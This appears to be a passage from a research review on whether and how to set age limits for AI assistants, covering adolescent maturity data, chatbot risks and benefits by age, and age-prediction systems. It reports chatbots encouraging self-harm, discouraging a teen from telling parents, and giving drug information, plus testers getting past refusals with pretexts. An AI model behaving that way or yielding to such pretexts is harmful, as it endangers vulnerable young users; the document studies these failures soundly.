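The older person scores 0.4 higher on average. The gap between two random people varies more than one person's score does, because both scores can be unusually high or low. Its standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The 15-year-old scores higher whenever the gap is below zero, which is 0.4 ÷ 1.41, or about 0.28 standard deviations, below the average gap. On a bell curve, that happens about 39% of the time, compared with 50% if age made no difference.

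The same calculation works for real tests, using published figures. Folker and colleagues report the average and spread of scores at each age. In the eleven-country study, age accounted for about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity, which works out to roughly 0.05 standard deviations a year.

| Trait | Ages | Gap in standard deviations | How often the younger person scores higher | Data |
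|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 14 and 17 | 0.48 | 37% | Folker and colleagues |
| Tower of London, puzzles solved | 14 and 17 | 0.37 | 40% | Folker and colleagues |
| Psychosocial maturity | 15 and 18 | 0.16 | 45% | Icenogle and colleagues |

These figures are approximate because real scores don't follow a perfect bell curve, and combining eleven countries adds variation unrelated to age. Noise in the tests also exaggerates the overlap between ages. If half the variation in scores were noise, the true gap in the worked example would be about 0.57 standard deviations, and the 15-year-old would still score higher in about 34% of pairs.

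Suppose a lawmaker wants to admit anyone who does at least as well as the median 18-year-old in the worked example. Of every 100 people, 50 qualify at age 18 and about 34 at age 15. An age limit of 18 shuts out those 34 and admits the 50 people aged 18 who fall short. Lowering the limit to 15 admits the 34, but also the 66 people their age who fall short. A lower limit wrongly excludes fewer people but wrongly admits more, and no limit avoids both mistakes.

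Some of this variation is physical. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* (2022) compared young people of the same calendar age but different skeletal maturity. Those with more mature bones had better working memory and faster processing. Verbal ability instead followed calendar age, perhaps because it depends on years of schooling and conversation. Calendar age is therefore a better guide to some abilities than to others.

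The studies show when the average person reaches adult level and stops improving, but many activities require much less ability, so people can be old enough for them sooner. A 12-year-old can use a calculator, for example, even though their working memory has not peaked. The studies did not measure how much judgment an activity requires, or how bad it would be to admit someone too early or exclude someone who was ready. A lawmaker would need to know both to choose an age from the data.

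### One age, several ages or individual tests

Stanford Law School's *No Single Age Fits All* concludes that neuroscience does not support any single age as safe or unsafe for social media. This is a good objection to the claim that a particular age limit is scientifically determined, but a weaker one to having a fixed limit at all, because the main arguments for a fixed limit are practical.

With a fixed age limit, a 15-year-old and their parents know without asking anyone whether the child may use an assistant. The limit is also simple to apply, since a provider needs to know only the child's age, and a court can easily check whether the provider followed the rule. It leaves little room for favouritism because nobody has to judge how mature the child is.

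People form biased opinions of children. *The Essence of Innocence* (2014) found that American students and police officers overestimated the ages of Black boys described as suspects in serious crimes by more than four years on average. An official who decided case by case which teenagers seemed mature could easily make the same mistake. In *Roper*, the Supreme Court accepted that some people under 18 are more mature than some adults will ever be, but it still drew a fixed line at 18 because it thought the risk of misjudging an individual was too serious.

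Critics can reply that a rule may be applied evenly and still be unfair, because a fixed age always errs against people who mature early and are just below it. It is also easy to apply only where people can readily prove their birth dates, which they can do at a polling station but often not online. Both objections have merit. The usual answer to the first is that the unfairness is temporary, since everyone excluded at 15 will be 18 in three years. That is more reassuring to a teenager who wants to buy fireworks than to one who needs information this week.

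Using *several ages* fits the two-track account better. Many legal systems already set different ages for driving, voting and alcohol. Countries can also phase in a single freedom, as when new drivers must first drive with an adult. Each step can then reflect how serious a mistake would be at that stage.

Setting different ages for different activities means more rules to remember, though, and each birthday still divides people whose abilities overlap. It also works only if someone can tell the activities apart. Drinking and voting happen in different places, but an assistant may handle a geometry problem and a break-up in the same conversation, so a provider could not simply set one age for calm decisions and another for emotional ones. It could, however, keep one minimum age for the service and vary the protections within it, which makes a mistake at any one birthday less serious.

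*Individual assessment* would in principle base access on maturity rather than age. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* (2022) shows what a test might look like. It followed 141 children between the ages of 11 and 18, measured their self-control, risky choices and processing of emotion, and used the scores to estimate a child's age to within about 10 months. But the more closely such an index matches a child's actual age, the less it adds to a birth certificate. A maturity test would therefore have to use the difference between the two ages, which reflects measurement error as well as maturity.

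Teenagers' scores also shift relative to one another over time. In the data from Folker and colleagues, the correlation between Tower of London scores at 14 and at 17 was only 0.26, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their exact place. Their growth models suggest that the underlying ranking was steadier, but a provider would have only the raw score. Sensitivity to harm may be even less stable. *Changing or stable?* (2024) measured how social media affected the same adolescents' mood in two separate periods and found a correlation of 0.11 between the effects. Teenagers whom a test cleared in one period could be among the more vulnerable in the next.

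A self-control test applied only to young people would also hold them to a standard that adults need not meet. Many adults would fail a serious test, and no legislature is likely to take away their accounts. For a product with tens of millions of young users, individual assessment looks like the weakest of the three options. The choice between one age threshold and several is closer, and it depends on what people do with the product.

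### Which uses of an assistant call for which kind of maturity

None of the studies above observed participants using an AI assistant, so the comparison below is an inference from the conditions that Icenogle and colleagues named: time pressure, emotional arousal and coercive influence.

| Closer to unhurried reasoning | Closer to an emotionally charged decision |
|---|---|
| Working through a chemistry problem | Asking whether life is worth living after failing the exam |
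| Drafting an essay over an afternoon | Drafting a reply to an ex-boyfriend minutes after an argument |
| Learning how the body uses energy | Asking for a crash diet after a cruel comment |
| Comparing savings accounts | Deciding whether to send money to a stranger who needs it "within the hour" |
| Having the assistant sort old files | Having it post a message while friends watch |

The subject matter is often the same on both sides, so a list of permitted topics would separate them badly. The difference is the user's situation. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) begins with a teenage girl lying awake at 2 a.m., worrying about a problem with a friend. Her question might look ordinary in the transcript.

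Most reported use by teenagers is of the kind on the left, such as schoolwork. In the Pew survey, more than four times as many teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork as for emotional support. If the comparison holds, most 16- and 17-year-olds bring close to adult reasoning to most of what they do with an assistant, so a total ban until 18 is hard to justify by their reasoning ability alone. The same evidence supports keeping extra protections for emotional conversations until at least 18. It doesn't show that 13-year-olds reason like adults, or that they can't safely get help with fractions.

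An assistant may also change the conditions in which a teenager makes a decision. It lets them ask an embarrassing question without friends watching, and it can suggest waiting until morning to send an angry message. But it can also produce a polished version of that message in seconds, when writing it without help would have given the anger time to fade.

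## How do the risks and benefits of assistants vary with age?

Younger children use chatbots more for role-play, some of it violent or sexual. Older teenagers use them more for schoolwork and are more likely to ask for advice about their feelings. These patterns come from surveys and usage records, which can't show how chatbots affected the users. The few experiments are short and measure learning or first impressions of a chatbot. None of the research shows that assistants become safe at 13, 16 or 18.

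### Young children

*Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 American children aged 6 to 10 by video call. The children were introduced to an AI called SmartBot and a teacher called Ms. Shelby, saw that both could write and make pictures, and answered the same questions about each. All but two said SmartBot was not alive. Eight said it had feelings, and eight said it always gave correct information. About half said it could think for itself.

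Asking whether a source is always correct is a strict test of trust, since a child might say no and still believe most of its answers. But the children had little other basis for judgment. When they guessed whether SmartBot or Ms. Shelby had made a text or picture, they were right 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 59% for adults.

Older children were no less likely than younger ones to attribute human qualities to SmartBot, but with 37 children, the study could detect only fairly large differences. It also included no 11- or 12-year-olds, so it can't show whether children outgrow these beliefs by 13.

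A parent's presence may affect how young children respond to a chatbot. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) recorded brain activity while young children used a chatbot alone and with a parent. When alone, children who strongly believed the chatbot could see or hear had more activity in a brain region involved in thinking about other minds. They had less when a parent joined in. Children with more of this activity when alone also tended to report feeling more scared by the end.

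In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children built their own chatbots. Those aged 8 to 13 made their chatbots more confident, while those aged 14 to 18 made theirs more transparent and said their trust depended on a chatbot admitting its limits. Some children called a chatbot trustworthy because it did what they had built it to do, even when they had built it to give wrong answers. The study could not separate the effect of age from the effects of setting and teaching.

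For *Gemini Under 13*, adults from Common Sense Media used child accounts to test Gemini's version for under-13s. They found that it told children clearly that it was a computer and not a friend, and that it refused to repeat stereotypes. But its answers averaged a reading level between 10th and 11th grade, suited to people of about 16. A 5-year-old and a 12-year-old got the same answers, even though Google knew their ages.

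Gemini's filters were inconsistent. It refused to say where to get caffeine but gave instructions for obtaining illegal drugs. It also gave information about dangerous household chemicals to users who had talked about hurting themselves earlier in the same chat. The testers found such replies easily and without tricks. But they published examples rather than a failure rate, so the assessment doesn't show how often an ordinary child would see one.

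### What children type at different ages

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison by age, based on what 3,363 people under 18 typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. The data came from Aura, a monitoring app that parents install on a child's phone or tablet, and several of the researchers work for the app's maker. A language model sorted each child's daily messages to each app into themes, and the researchers checked a sample against human judgments.

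Teenagers aged 16 and 17 used the chatbot as a tool on 80% of these days, for example to solve a problem or edit an essay. Violence appeared on 6% to 8% of their days, and sexual or romantic role-play on 2% to 8%. Children under 12 used the chatbot as a tool on only about half of their days, while violence appeared on 15% to 24% and sexual role-play on 11% to 19%.

Age may not explain all of this large difference. The age comparison pools ChatGPT with companion apps such as Character.AI, where role-play is much more common, so the difference may partly reflect which apps younger children chose. Parents who monitor a 10-year-old may also have different worries from parents who monitor a 17-year-old. The figures count days rather than children, which gives heavy users more weight. "Violence" includes punches in a made-up story. Some recorded ages are clearly wrong, since eight users were listed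 as one year old.

More than 100 children used ChatGPT for romantic role-play, and more than 450 chatted with it as they would with a friend.

About 16% of the children asked an AI app for sexual material or information at least once. The researchers' examples include asking for a picture of a naked girl and asking what a condom is. A filter that blocked both requests would protect a child from nude images but also deny a teenager useful information about condoms.

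### Emotional reliance

In an experiment on what draws young teenagers to a chatbot, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025, *I am here for you*) showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two chatbot conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there. In the other, it gave similar advice in a plainer style and mentioned that AI has no feelings.

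Of the teenagers who expressed a view, 67% preferred the warmer chatbot, 14% preferred the plainer one, and the rest liked both equally. Parents also preferred the warmer one, but by a smaller margin, 53% to 29%. On a five-point scale, the teenagers rated emotional closeness at 3.62 for the warmer chatbot and 2.83 for the plainer one. Their trust ratings differed less, at 3.95 for the warmer chatbot and 3.64 for the plainer one.

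Kim and colleagues concluded that the two styles seemed similarly helpful because the difference in helpfulness ratings was not statistically significant. But the average difference was 0.41 points, larger than the difference in trust, so a plainer style may be less helpful.

Teenagers who preferred the warmer chatbot had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one, by about half a standard deviation or slightly more. Only about 35 teenagers preferred the plainer style, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. Younger participants trusted the warmer chatbot a little more, but age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. Participants spent a few minutes reading someone else's conversation, so the experiment measured how much the chatbots appealed to them, not whether they would come to depend on one.

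Studies that follow the same people over time can help show whether distress leads to reliance on AI or reliance leads to distress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study of Chinese adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, largely because distressed teenagers used it to escape or to feel connected. Dependence did not predict worse mental health later.

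This is evidence against the idea that chatbots make healthy teenagers depressed, but it doesn't rule out harm to a small, vulnerable group, which an average can hide. The purpose of use also seems to matter. In the studies that Nagata and colleagues reviewed, many of them of university students and other young adults, use for companionship was associated with worse mental health, while use for learning usually was not.

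### Advice on mental health

*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports the first nationally representative American survey of this practice. In February and March 2025, 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 were asked whether they had used generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Overall, 13.1% had, and the rate was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21. Of the users, 92.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful.

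The team repeated the survey that November with 1,009 people and slightly different wording. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share had risen to 19.2%. The unweighted share was about 10% at ages 12 to 14, 19% at 15 to 17 and 25% at 18 to 21. Most users again found the advice helpful, though two-thirds of them called it only "somewhat" helpful. About 63% had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way, and only 16% had told a parent, teacher, doctor or other trusted adult.

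People can find advice helpful because it is good or because it flatters them, and the surveys can't separate the two. In the surveys, young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot too, which suggests that chatbots often add to professional care.

About 40% of American 12- to 17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no treatment, according to figures that McBain and colleagues cite. For them, a fair comparison is between a chatbot and no help at all. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a study of adolescents who had injured themselves, one participant called chatbots "dull and stupid sometimes" but "surprisingly helpful when you have nobody else to talk to". Another described ChatGPT as a little online therapist. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes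 how a companion chatbot that is always available can comfort teenagers whose friends and family are out of reach, though they may also come to prefer confiding in it.

Trials offer some support for the benefits. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a combined analysis in which conversational agents reduced depression and distress in some settings, although the studies were short and their results varied widely. The gains may not last. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, describes a study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions. Symptoms had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months.

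Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that general-purpose assistants should connect users with proven support. They think an assistant that refuses to talk and gives out a crisis number can fail a teenager who needs immediate help, but they also warn against open-ended imitation therapy. Their proposal would keep assistants available to isolated teenagers without treating the assistants as therapists, but it still needs testing.

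### Self-harm and suicide

*Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) summarises a survey by Hinduja and Patchin of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of those who used chatbots, 47.1% reported at least one harm, most often a request for uncomfortable personal information. Between 13% and 15% said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Thirteen-year-olds reported higher rates of harm than older teenagers. The survey relied on teenagers' accounts rather than transcripts, and it can't show whether 12-year-olds fare worse because it included no one under 13.

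In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) posed as adolescents facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use in conversations with 25 chatbots. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged 83.3% of the general-purpose assistants' responses appropriate, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. The assistants referred the user to specific help in 73.3% of conversations, and the companion chatbots did so in 11.1%.

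Another test that year produced worse results for ChatGPT. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, invented three 13-year-olds interested in self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse. It collected 1,200 responses to 60 prepared prompts, and Education Week (2025) reports that more than half of the responses were harmful.

The two tests measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Brewster's team described a young person in trouble and checked whether the assistant responded with good care. The campaign group also tried to get dangerous information, and when ChatGPT refused, the group's researchers sometimes said they needed the answer for a presentation or a friend. An assistant may respond well to a plea for help and still be easy to persuade after it refuses a dangerous request. Both tests predate ChatGPT for Teens. Neither compared users who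 differed only in age, so they can't show at what age the danger declines.

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research that relied almost entirely on simulated conversations, most of them a single message and reply. Chatbots did worse when the signs of risk were indirect or emerged gradually, as they do with many teenagers. The review found no study that followed real young users to see whether chatbots raised or lowered their risk of suicide.

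The best-known evidence of harm comes from individual deaths. Zuromski and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot that discussed suicide with him and did not encourage him to seek help. They also describe a 16-year-old boy who died in 2025 after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. The younger boy used Character.AI, as did a 13-year-old girl who died by suicide, and the older boy used ChatGPT. Families have sued, and JCOTS counts five wrongful death suits against OpenAI by November 2025.

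Lawsuits can reveal months of private conversation that no survey would capture, but they don't show how common such conversations are, and a court may still have to decide how far the chatbot contributed to a death. All three teenagers were old enough for an age limit of 13. If enforced, a limit of 16 would have excluded two of them, and a limit of 18 would have excluded all three. But three cases are far too few to choose a threshold from, and JCOTS also found documented emotional harms among adults.

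### Learning

The strongest experiments are in education. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey as they practised mathematics. One group used a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would give answers, a second used a tutoring version that gave hints instead, and a third worked without AI.

*Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an unrestricted chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without it. Students with a tutoring version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI.

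Trials of newer tutoring systems have found gains:

| Trial | Students | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) | 165 in five UK secondary schools | Google's LearnLM model, supervised by human tutors, against human tutors alone | 66.2% solved new problems on the next topic, against 60.7% |
| *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) | 1,763 junior secondary students in Sierra Leone | Mathematics classes asked to use Gemini's Guided Learning for half their lessons over eight weeks, against other classes | Scores 0.258 standard deviations higher |
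| gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* | High school students | A tutor that chose problems for each student, against a control group | Final test scores 0.15 standard deviations higher |

The learning gain in the Sierra Leone trial would move an average student to about the 60th percentile of the comparison group. This figure includes everyone in the classes assigned to Gemini, even the 31% who did not engage with it, so it is a realistic estimate of what a school would gain. Ghahramani (2026) announced the result for Google DeepMind, which belongs to the company that makes Gemini, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. The trial is still strong evidence because the researchers registered their plan in advance and assigned classes at random.

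In that trial, teachers built Gemini into their lessons. A student doing homework alone can ask an ordinary assistant for the answer, as students in the unrestricted group in Turkey could, and may not check it. *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* found that most teenagers had little trust in AI's answers, yet most did not regularly verify them.

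All four trials took place in secondary schools, so they can't show whether younger pupils would gain more or less. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* suggests that uncritical use is a greater risk in primary school, where children are still learning to monitor their own thinking. That is plausible, but these trials did not test it. For secondary students, the results provide much clearer support for controlling how an assistant teaches than for setting a minimum age.

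### Looking for a threshold

To find a threshold, researchers would need to compare people just below and just above it who use the same assistant, and measure what happens to them. The closest studies each lack part of this design.

| Study | Ages compared | Thresholds within its range | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 11 to 15 | 13 | Reactions to written conversations |
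| Maheux and colleagues | Each year from 10 to 17, with younger children grouped | 13 and 16 | What children typed |
| Hinduja and Patchin | 13 to 17 | 16 | Harms that teenagers reported |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 12 to 14, 15 to 17 and 18 to 21 | 18 | Use for advice and perceived helpfulness |

The November survey's age bands are too wide to show a sudden change at 13 or 16, because each age falls in the middle of a band. The survey does divide people at 18, but a steady rise of two or three percentage points a year would give much the same averages as a jump at that age. Even a real jump would show only that more people asked for advice, which could be good or bad for them.

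### What expert bodies recommend

Expert bodies have had to rely on judgment to set age recommendations. Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) recommends no chatbots for children aged 5 and under, and use only under adult supervision from 6 to 12. It describes independent use from 13 to 17 as safe only for schoolwork, homework and creative projects. It advises everyone under 18 against using chatbots for companionship, mental health advice or emotional support.

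The group's reasons are most specific for the youngest children, who it says can't reliably tell AI from real people. In its assessment of Gemini for under-13s, it gives no comparable reason for dropping supervision at 13. Limiting teenagers to schoolwork fits the evidence better, since the worst documented harms involve emotional conversations. But the advice against all emotional support also applies to teenagers who have nobody else to talk to, and no study has measured whether they are better off without the chatbot.

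The American Psychological Association's 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescent well-being makes ten recommendations. As Nagata and colleagues list them, none sets a minimum age. The recommendations call for AI products for adolescents to differ from those for adults, for healthy boundaries in simulated relationships, for accurate health information and for uses that help young people develop. Nagata and colleagues add that regulation should go beyond age restrictions, partly because young people can get around age checks. They say it should also require basic protections, such as detecting when a user is in crisis and referring them to help.

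## How well can an assistant infer a user's age from conversations and account activity?

Extra protections can help teenagers only if the provider recognises them as teenagers. To find minors who gave a false age, OpenAI looks mainly at patterns in how people use their accounts, and Anthropic looks at what they write. In tests, chatbots nearly always recognise a child who states an age or school grade. They do far worse with an 11-year-old who only asks for help with a science project. OpenAI hasn't published its system's error rate, so most of the evidence comes from outside researchers and one figure in the press.

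### How ChatGPT moves an account into the teen version

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists these signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is usually active, usage patterns over time, and the age the person gave. OpenAI's current help page also lists the general topics the person talks about.

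Each signal of a user's age is weak on its own. An account that goes quiet during school hours might belong to a pupil or a teacher, and a question about quadratic equations might come from a parent checking homework. An account that shows both signals and gets busy again every August before term starts is more likely to be a pupil's, though it could still be a teacher's.

This kind of model usually combines the signals into a score, such as a 70% chance that the user is a minor. The provider then picks a cutoff and treats everyone who scores above it as a minor. OpenAI has published neither its scores nor its cutoff, but it says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information, which suggests a fairly low cutoff.

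When ChatGPT predicts that a user is under 18, it automatically switches the account to the teen version, even if the birth date on file is an adult's, such as one in 1990. The account stays open, and a user switched from an adult account gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

OpenAI also repeats its predictions, so it can move an account out of the adult version after months of use. Repeating them gives the software more chances to find teenagers it missed when the account had less history, but also more chances to flag adults by mistake.

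Adults misclassified as teens can appeal through Persona with a selfie, an ID or both, depending on their country. If the user sends an ID, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the selfie with the photo. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that account's age, so later predictions would not correct a mistaken confirmation. In January OpenAI promised that misclassified users would always have a simple way to appeal. On its current help page, OpenAI promises this to adults whom a new prediction has moved into the teen group, and tells others to check whether their account offers the option.

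Appeals only correct errors that place adults in the teen version. Those adults run into refusals and have a reason to complain, but a 15-year-old in the adult version has no reason to report the mistake. Soon after the rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described complaints from adults stuck in the teen version, some of them paying subscribers. One user threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. These complaints show that adults are misclassified, but not how often. Even a full count of successful appeals would undercount these errors, because it would omit people who gave up or left.

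### How Anthropic finds and removes minors

Claude has no teen version, so Anthropic looks for minors to close their accounts. Everyone who opens an account must affirm that they are at least 18. Anthropic says that if a user later says in a conversation that they are under 18, a classifier (a small AI model that scans conversations for one particular thing) flags it for review. Anthropic disables the account if the review confirms that it belongs to a minor. When Anthropic described this process, it was also developing a classifier for subtler signs of age.

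Anthropic announced flagging in December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was working with Persona on a check that would ask some users for a government ID and a live selfie. A privacy policy due to take effect in July 2026 allowed such checks "in certain circumstances", which an Anthropic engineer said meant a small subset of users. Anthropic can look at Persona's records when reviewing an appeal.

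OpenAI moves the account first and lets the adult object afterwards, while Anthropic, whose mistakes cost an adult more, describes a review before it disables anything. (Gizmodo calls the deactivation automatic, which leaves out the review.)

A detector that relies on users stating their age should flag few adults, but it will miss most minors who know the age limit and don't mention their age. Anthropic's account of its safeguards doesn't report how often its detection misses minors or wrongly flags adults, though it does report how often Claude responds appropriately to messages about suicide.

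### The 12% figure

The only public error rate for ChatGPT's age prediction is a 12% miss rate, which the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026. The Decoder and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* both repeat the figure. It came up in the dispute inside OpenAI over the planned Adult Mode.

Neither account gives the ages of the minors, the number of cases, the cutoff or the false-flag rate. Without these details, the 12% average is hard to interpret. It could mean that the software missed 2% of 13-year-olds and 25% of 17-year-olds, or the reverse, which would be much worse.

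The system may have improved since March. But The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026) pointed out that when OpenAI launched the teen version in August, it still did not say how accurate the predictions were.

### An illustration with a billion users

Suppose an assistant has 1 billion users, 10% of them minors. These figures are close to those reported for ChatGPT. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cites OpenAI's claim of more than 1 billion weekly users, and the Journal reported about 100 million minors. This example applies the 12% miss rate to everyone under 18 and uses an invented false-flag rate of 5%.

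| | Minors | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 million | 900 million | 1 billion |
| In the teen version | 88 million | 45 million | 133 million |
| In the adult version | 12 million | 855 million | 867 million |

The software misses 12 million minors and wrongly flags 45 million adults as minors. Of the 133 million people it flags, 88 million (about 66%) are minors, so about one in three people in the teen version is an adult.

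This calculation assumes that the software has to find every minor, but some teenagers give their real birth date. If half of them do, the software has to search 950 million people who claim to be adults, 50 million of whom are minors. With the same error rates, it finds 44 million of those minors, misses 6 million and still flags 45 million adults. Fewer minors end up in the adult version, but slightly more than half of the people it flags are now adults.

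The effect of moving OpenAI's cutoff can be calculated if minors' and adults' scores each follow a bell curve with the same spread. If 5% of adults score above the cutoff and 12% of minors score below it, the cutoff is 1.645 standard deviations above the adult average and 1.175 standard deviations below the minors' average. The averages are therefore 2.82 standard deviations apart, and that distance determines every other pair of error rates the same software could produce.

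| False-flag rate | Miss rate | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Minors as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 31 million | 9 million | 88% |
| 5% | 12% | 12 million | 45 million | 66% |
| 10% | 6% | 6 million | 90 million | 51% |
| 20% | 2% | 2 million | 180 million | 35% |

Going from the second row to the third finds about 6 million more minors and flags 45 million more adults, roughly eight for each extra minor. The next step flags about 24 more adults for each extra minor. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, but the number of adults flagged for each additional minor will usually rise, because the minors who are easiest to identify are found first.

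Wrongly restricting eight adults for each minor caught might be acceptable if the adults can regain access to their content with a selfie, but it would be hard to defend if they lost their accounts. To restrict fewer adults and also miss fewer minors, the provider needs better signals or a model that makes better use of them.

### Guessing age from what people type

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity could tell a child's age from a conversation. The researchers wrote the messages themselves, without child participants, to simulate users aged 5, 7, 9 and 11. They drew on school curricula and on age ratings for television and games, and misspelled the younger children's messages to match their writing level. Some messages stated an age, a birthday or a school grade. Others only hinted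 at the user's age, as when a simulated 7-year-old asked how to play a Mario game. For comparison, the researchers also wrote hints for teenagers (studying for an advanced computer science exam) and adults (negotiating a salary).

The researchers ran 1,050 experiments without logging in, some with a single message and some with a series of messages in one chat. After each message, a script asked the chatbot to estimate the user's age. For a child, they counted any estimate under 13 as correct.

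When the message stated the child's age or grade, the chatbots were right 93% of the time in short chats and 99% in long ones. From a single hint they were right 19% of the time, and after six hints 42%. The averages hide large differences by age:

| Age of the simulated child | Correct after one hint | Correct after six hints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 3% | 7% |

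The chatbots probably recognized the 5-year-olds by misspellings such as "kindrgartin". The 11-year-olds wrote in correct sentences, and after six hints the chatbots identified them as under 13 in only one conversation out of 15. Failing to recognize 11-year-olds matters more than failing to recognize 5-year-olds, because the rise in use between ages 9 and 13 in the American surveys suggests that far more 11-year-olds use chatbots by themselves.

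The chatbots did better with older users. In long chats, they put teenagers in the right group 87% of the time and adults 99%. Figueira and colleagues suspect that the chatbots avoid saying that a user is a child. Part of their evidence is that the chatbots willingly gave an estimate after only 46% of the children's single hints. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so the low scores reflect both inability and reluctance.

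Some of the other evidence for deliberate avoidance is weaker. In one chat, ChatGPT received a birth date in July 2020, calculated that the user was 5, then changed its answer to 16 because the year was 2026, which looks like an arithmetic error. Meta AI wrote to 5-year-olds in a childish style while estimating that they were over 20, but language models tend to copy the user's writing style and can do so without estimating the user's age.

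A system designed for the task can do much better. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built one around a small version of Gemini. It separates clues about the current user from clues about other people, so that a father who writes "my son has a maths test" isn't mistaken for a minor. It also compares the conversation with similar examples and must quote the user's words that support its decision.

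Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 1,665 synthetic conversations in Chinese. Half involved minors, and none stated the user's age or stage of life directly. The system flagged 90.4% of the minors, and 93.6% of the users it flagged were minors.

The share of flagged users who are minors would be lower in a population that is 90% adults. The published figures imply that the system flagged about 6% of adults. In a group of 1,000 users with 100 minors, it would flag 90 minors and 56 adults, so only 62% of those it flagged would be minors.

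Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each one did. The false-flag rates and the last column below are calculated from their results in the same way.

| Version | Miss rate | False-flag rate | Minors as a share of those flagged, if 10% of users are minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10% | 6% | 62% |
| Without similar examples, timing or other context | 8% | 14% | 42% |
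| Without the need to quote evidence | 14% | 5% | 65% |
| Same language model, asked directly | 12% | 18% | 35% |

Without the added context, the system found a few more minors but flagged more than twice as many adults. Without the quoting requirement, it flagged slightly fewer adults but missed more minors. The full system missed fewer minors and flagged fewer adults than the plain language model, which moving a cutoff could not achieve.

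The system could do better or worse on real users. Zhang and colleagues chose adults who are hard to distinguish from minors, such as university students and people preparing for professional exams, so the system might mistake a smaller share of adults for minors in an ordinary population. But they generated the conversations from scenarios tied to a stage of life. A minor fixing a spreadsheet may reveal nothing about their age, and the system treats users as adults when it lacks evidence, so it could miss well over 10% of real minors.

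People also find the task hard. Zhang and colleagues gave 50 non-expert adults 40 of the conversations, most of them difficult. The adults were right 73% of the time overall and 55% of the time on the borderline cases, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Guessing age from a voice

Young children often talk to assistants instead of typing. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that accept audio on recordings of 278 American children aged about 5 to 11, asking each model whether the speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18, and how old they were.

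The models classified the child as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their answers, depending on the model and the recordings. GPT-4o Audio Preview, an OpenAI model since retired, had both the lowest rate, on clips of about 30 seconds, and the highest, when the researchers cut the same kind of clip to six seconds.

Given only transcripts of the 30-second clips, Gemini and GPT-4o judged more than half of the children to be over 13. With the audio, Gemini's error rate was 11.6% and GPT-4o's was 2.5%. An app that transcribes speech before estimating age therefore loses much of the useful evidence.

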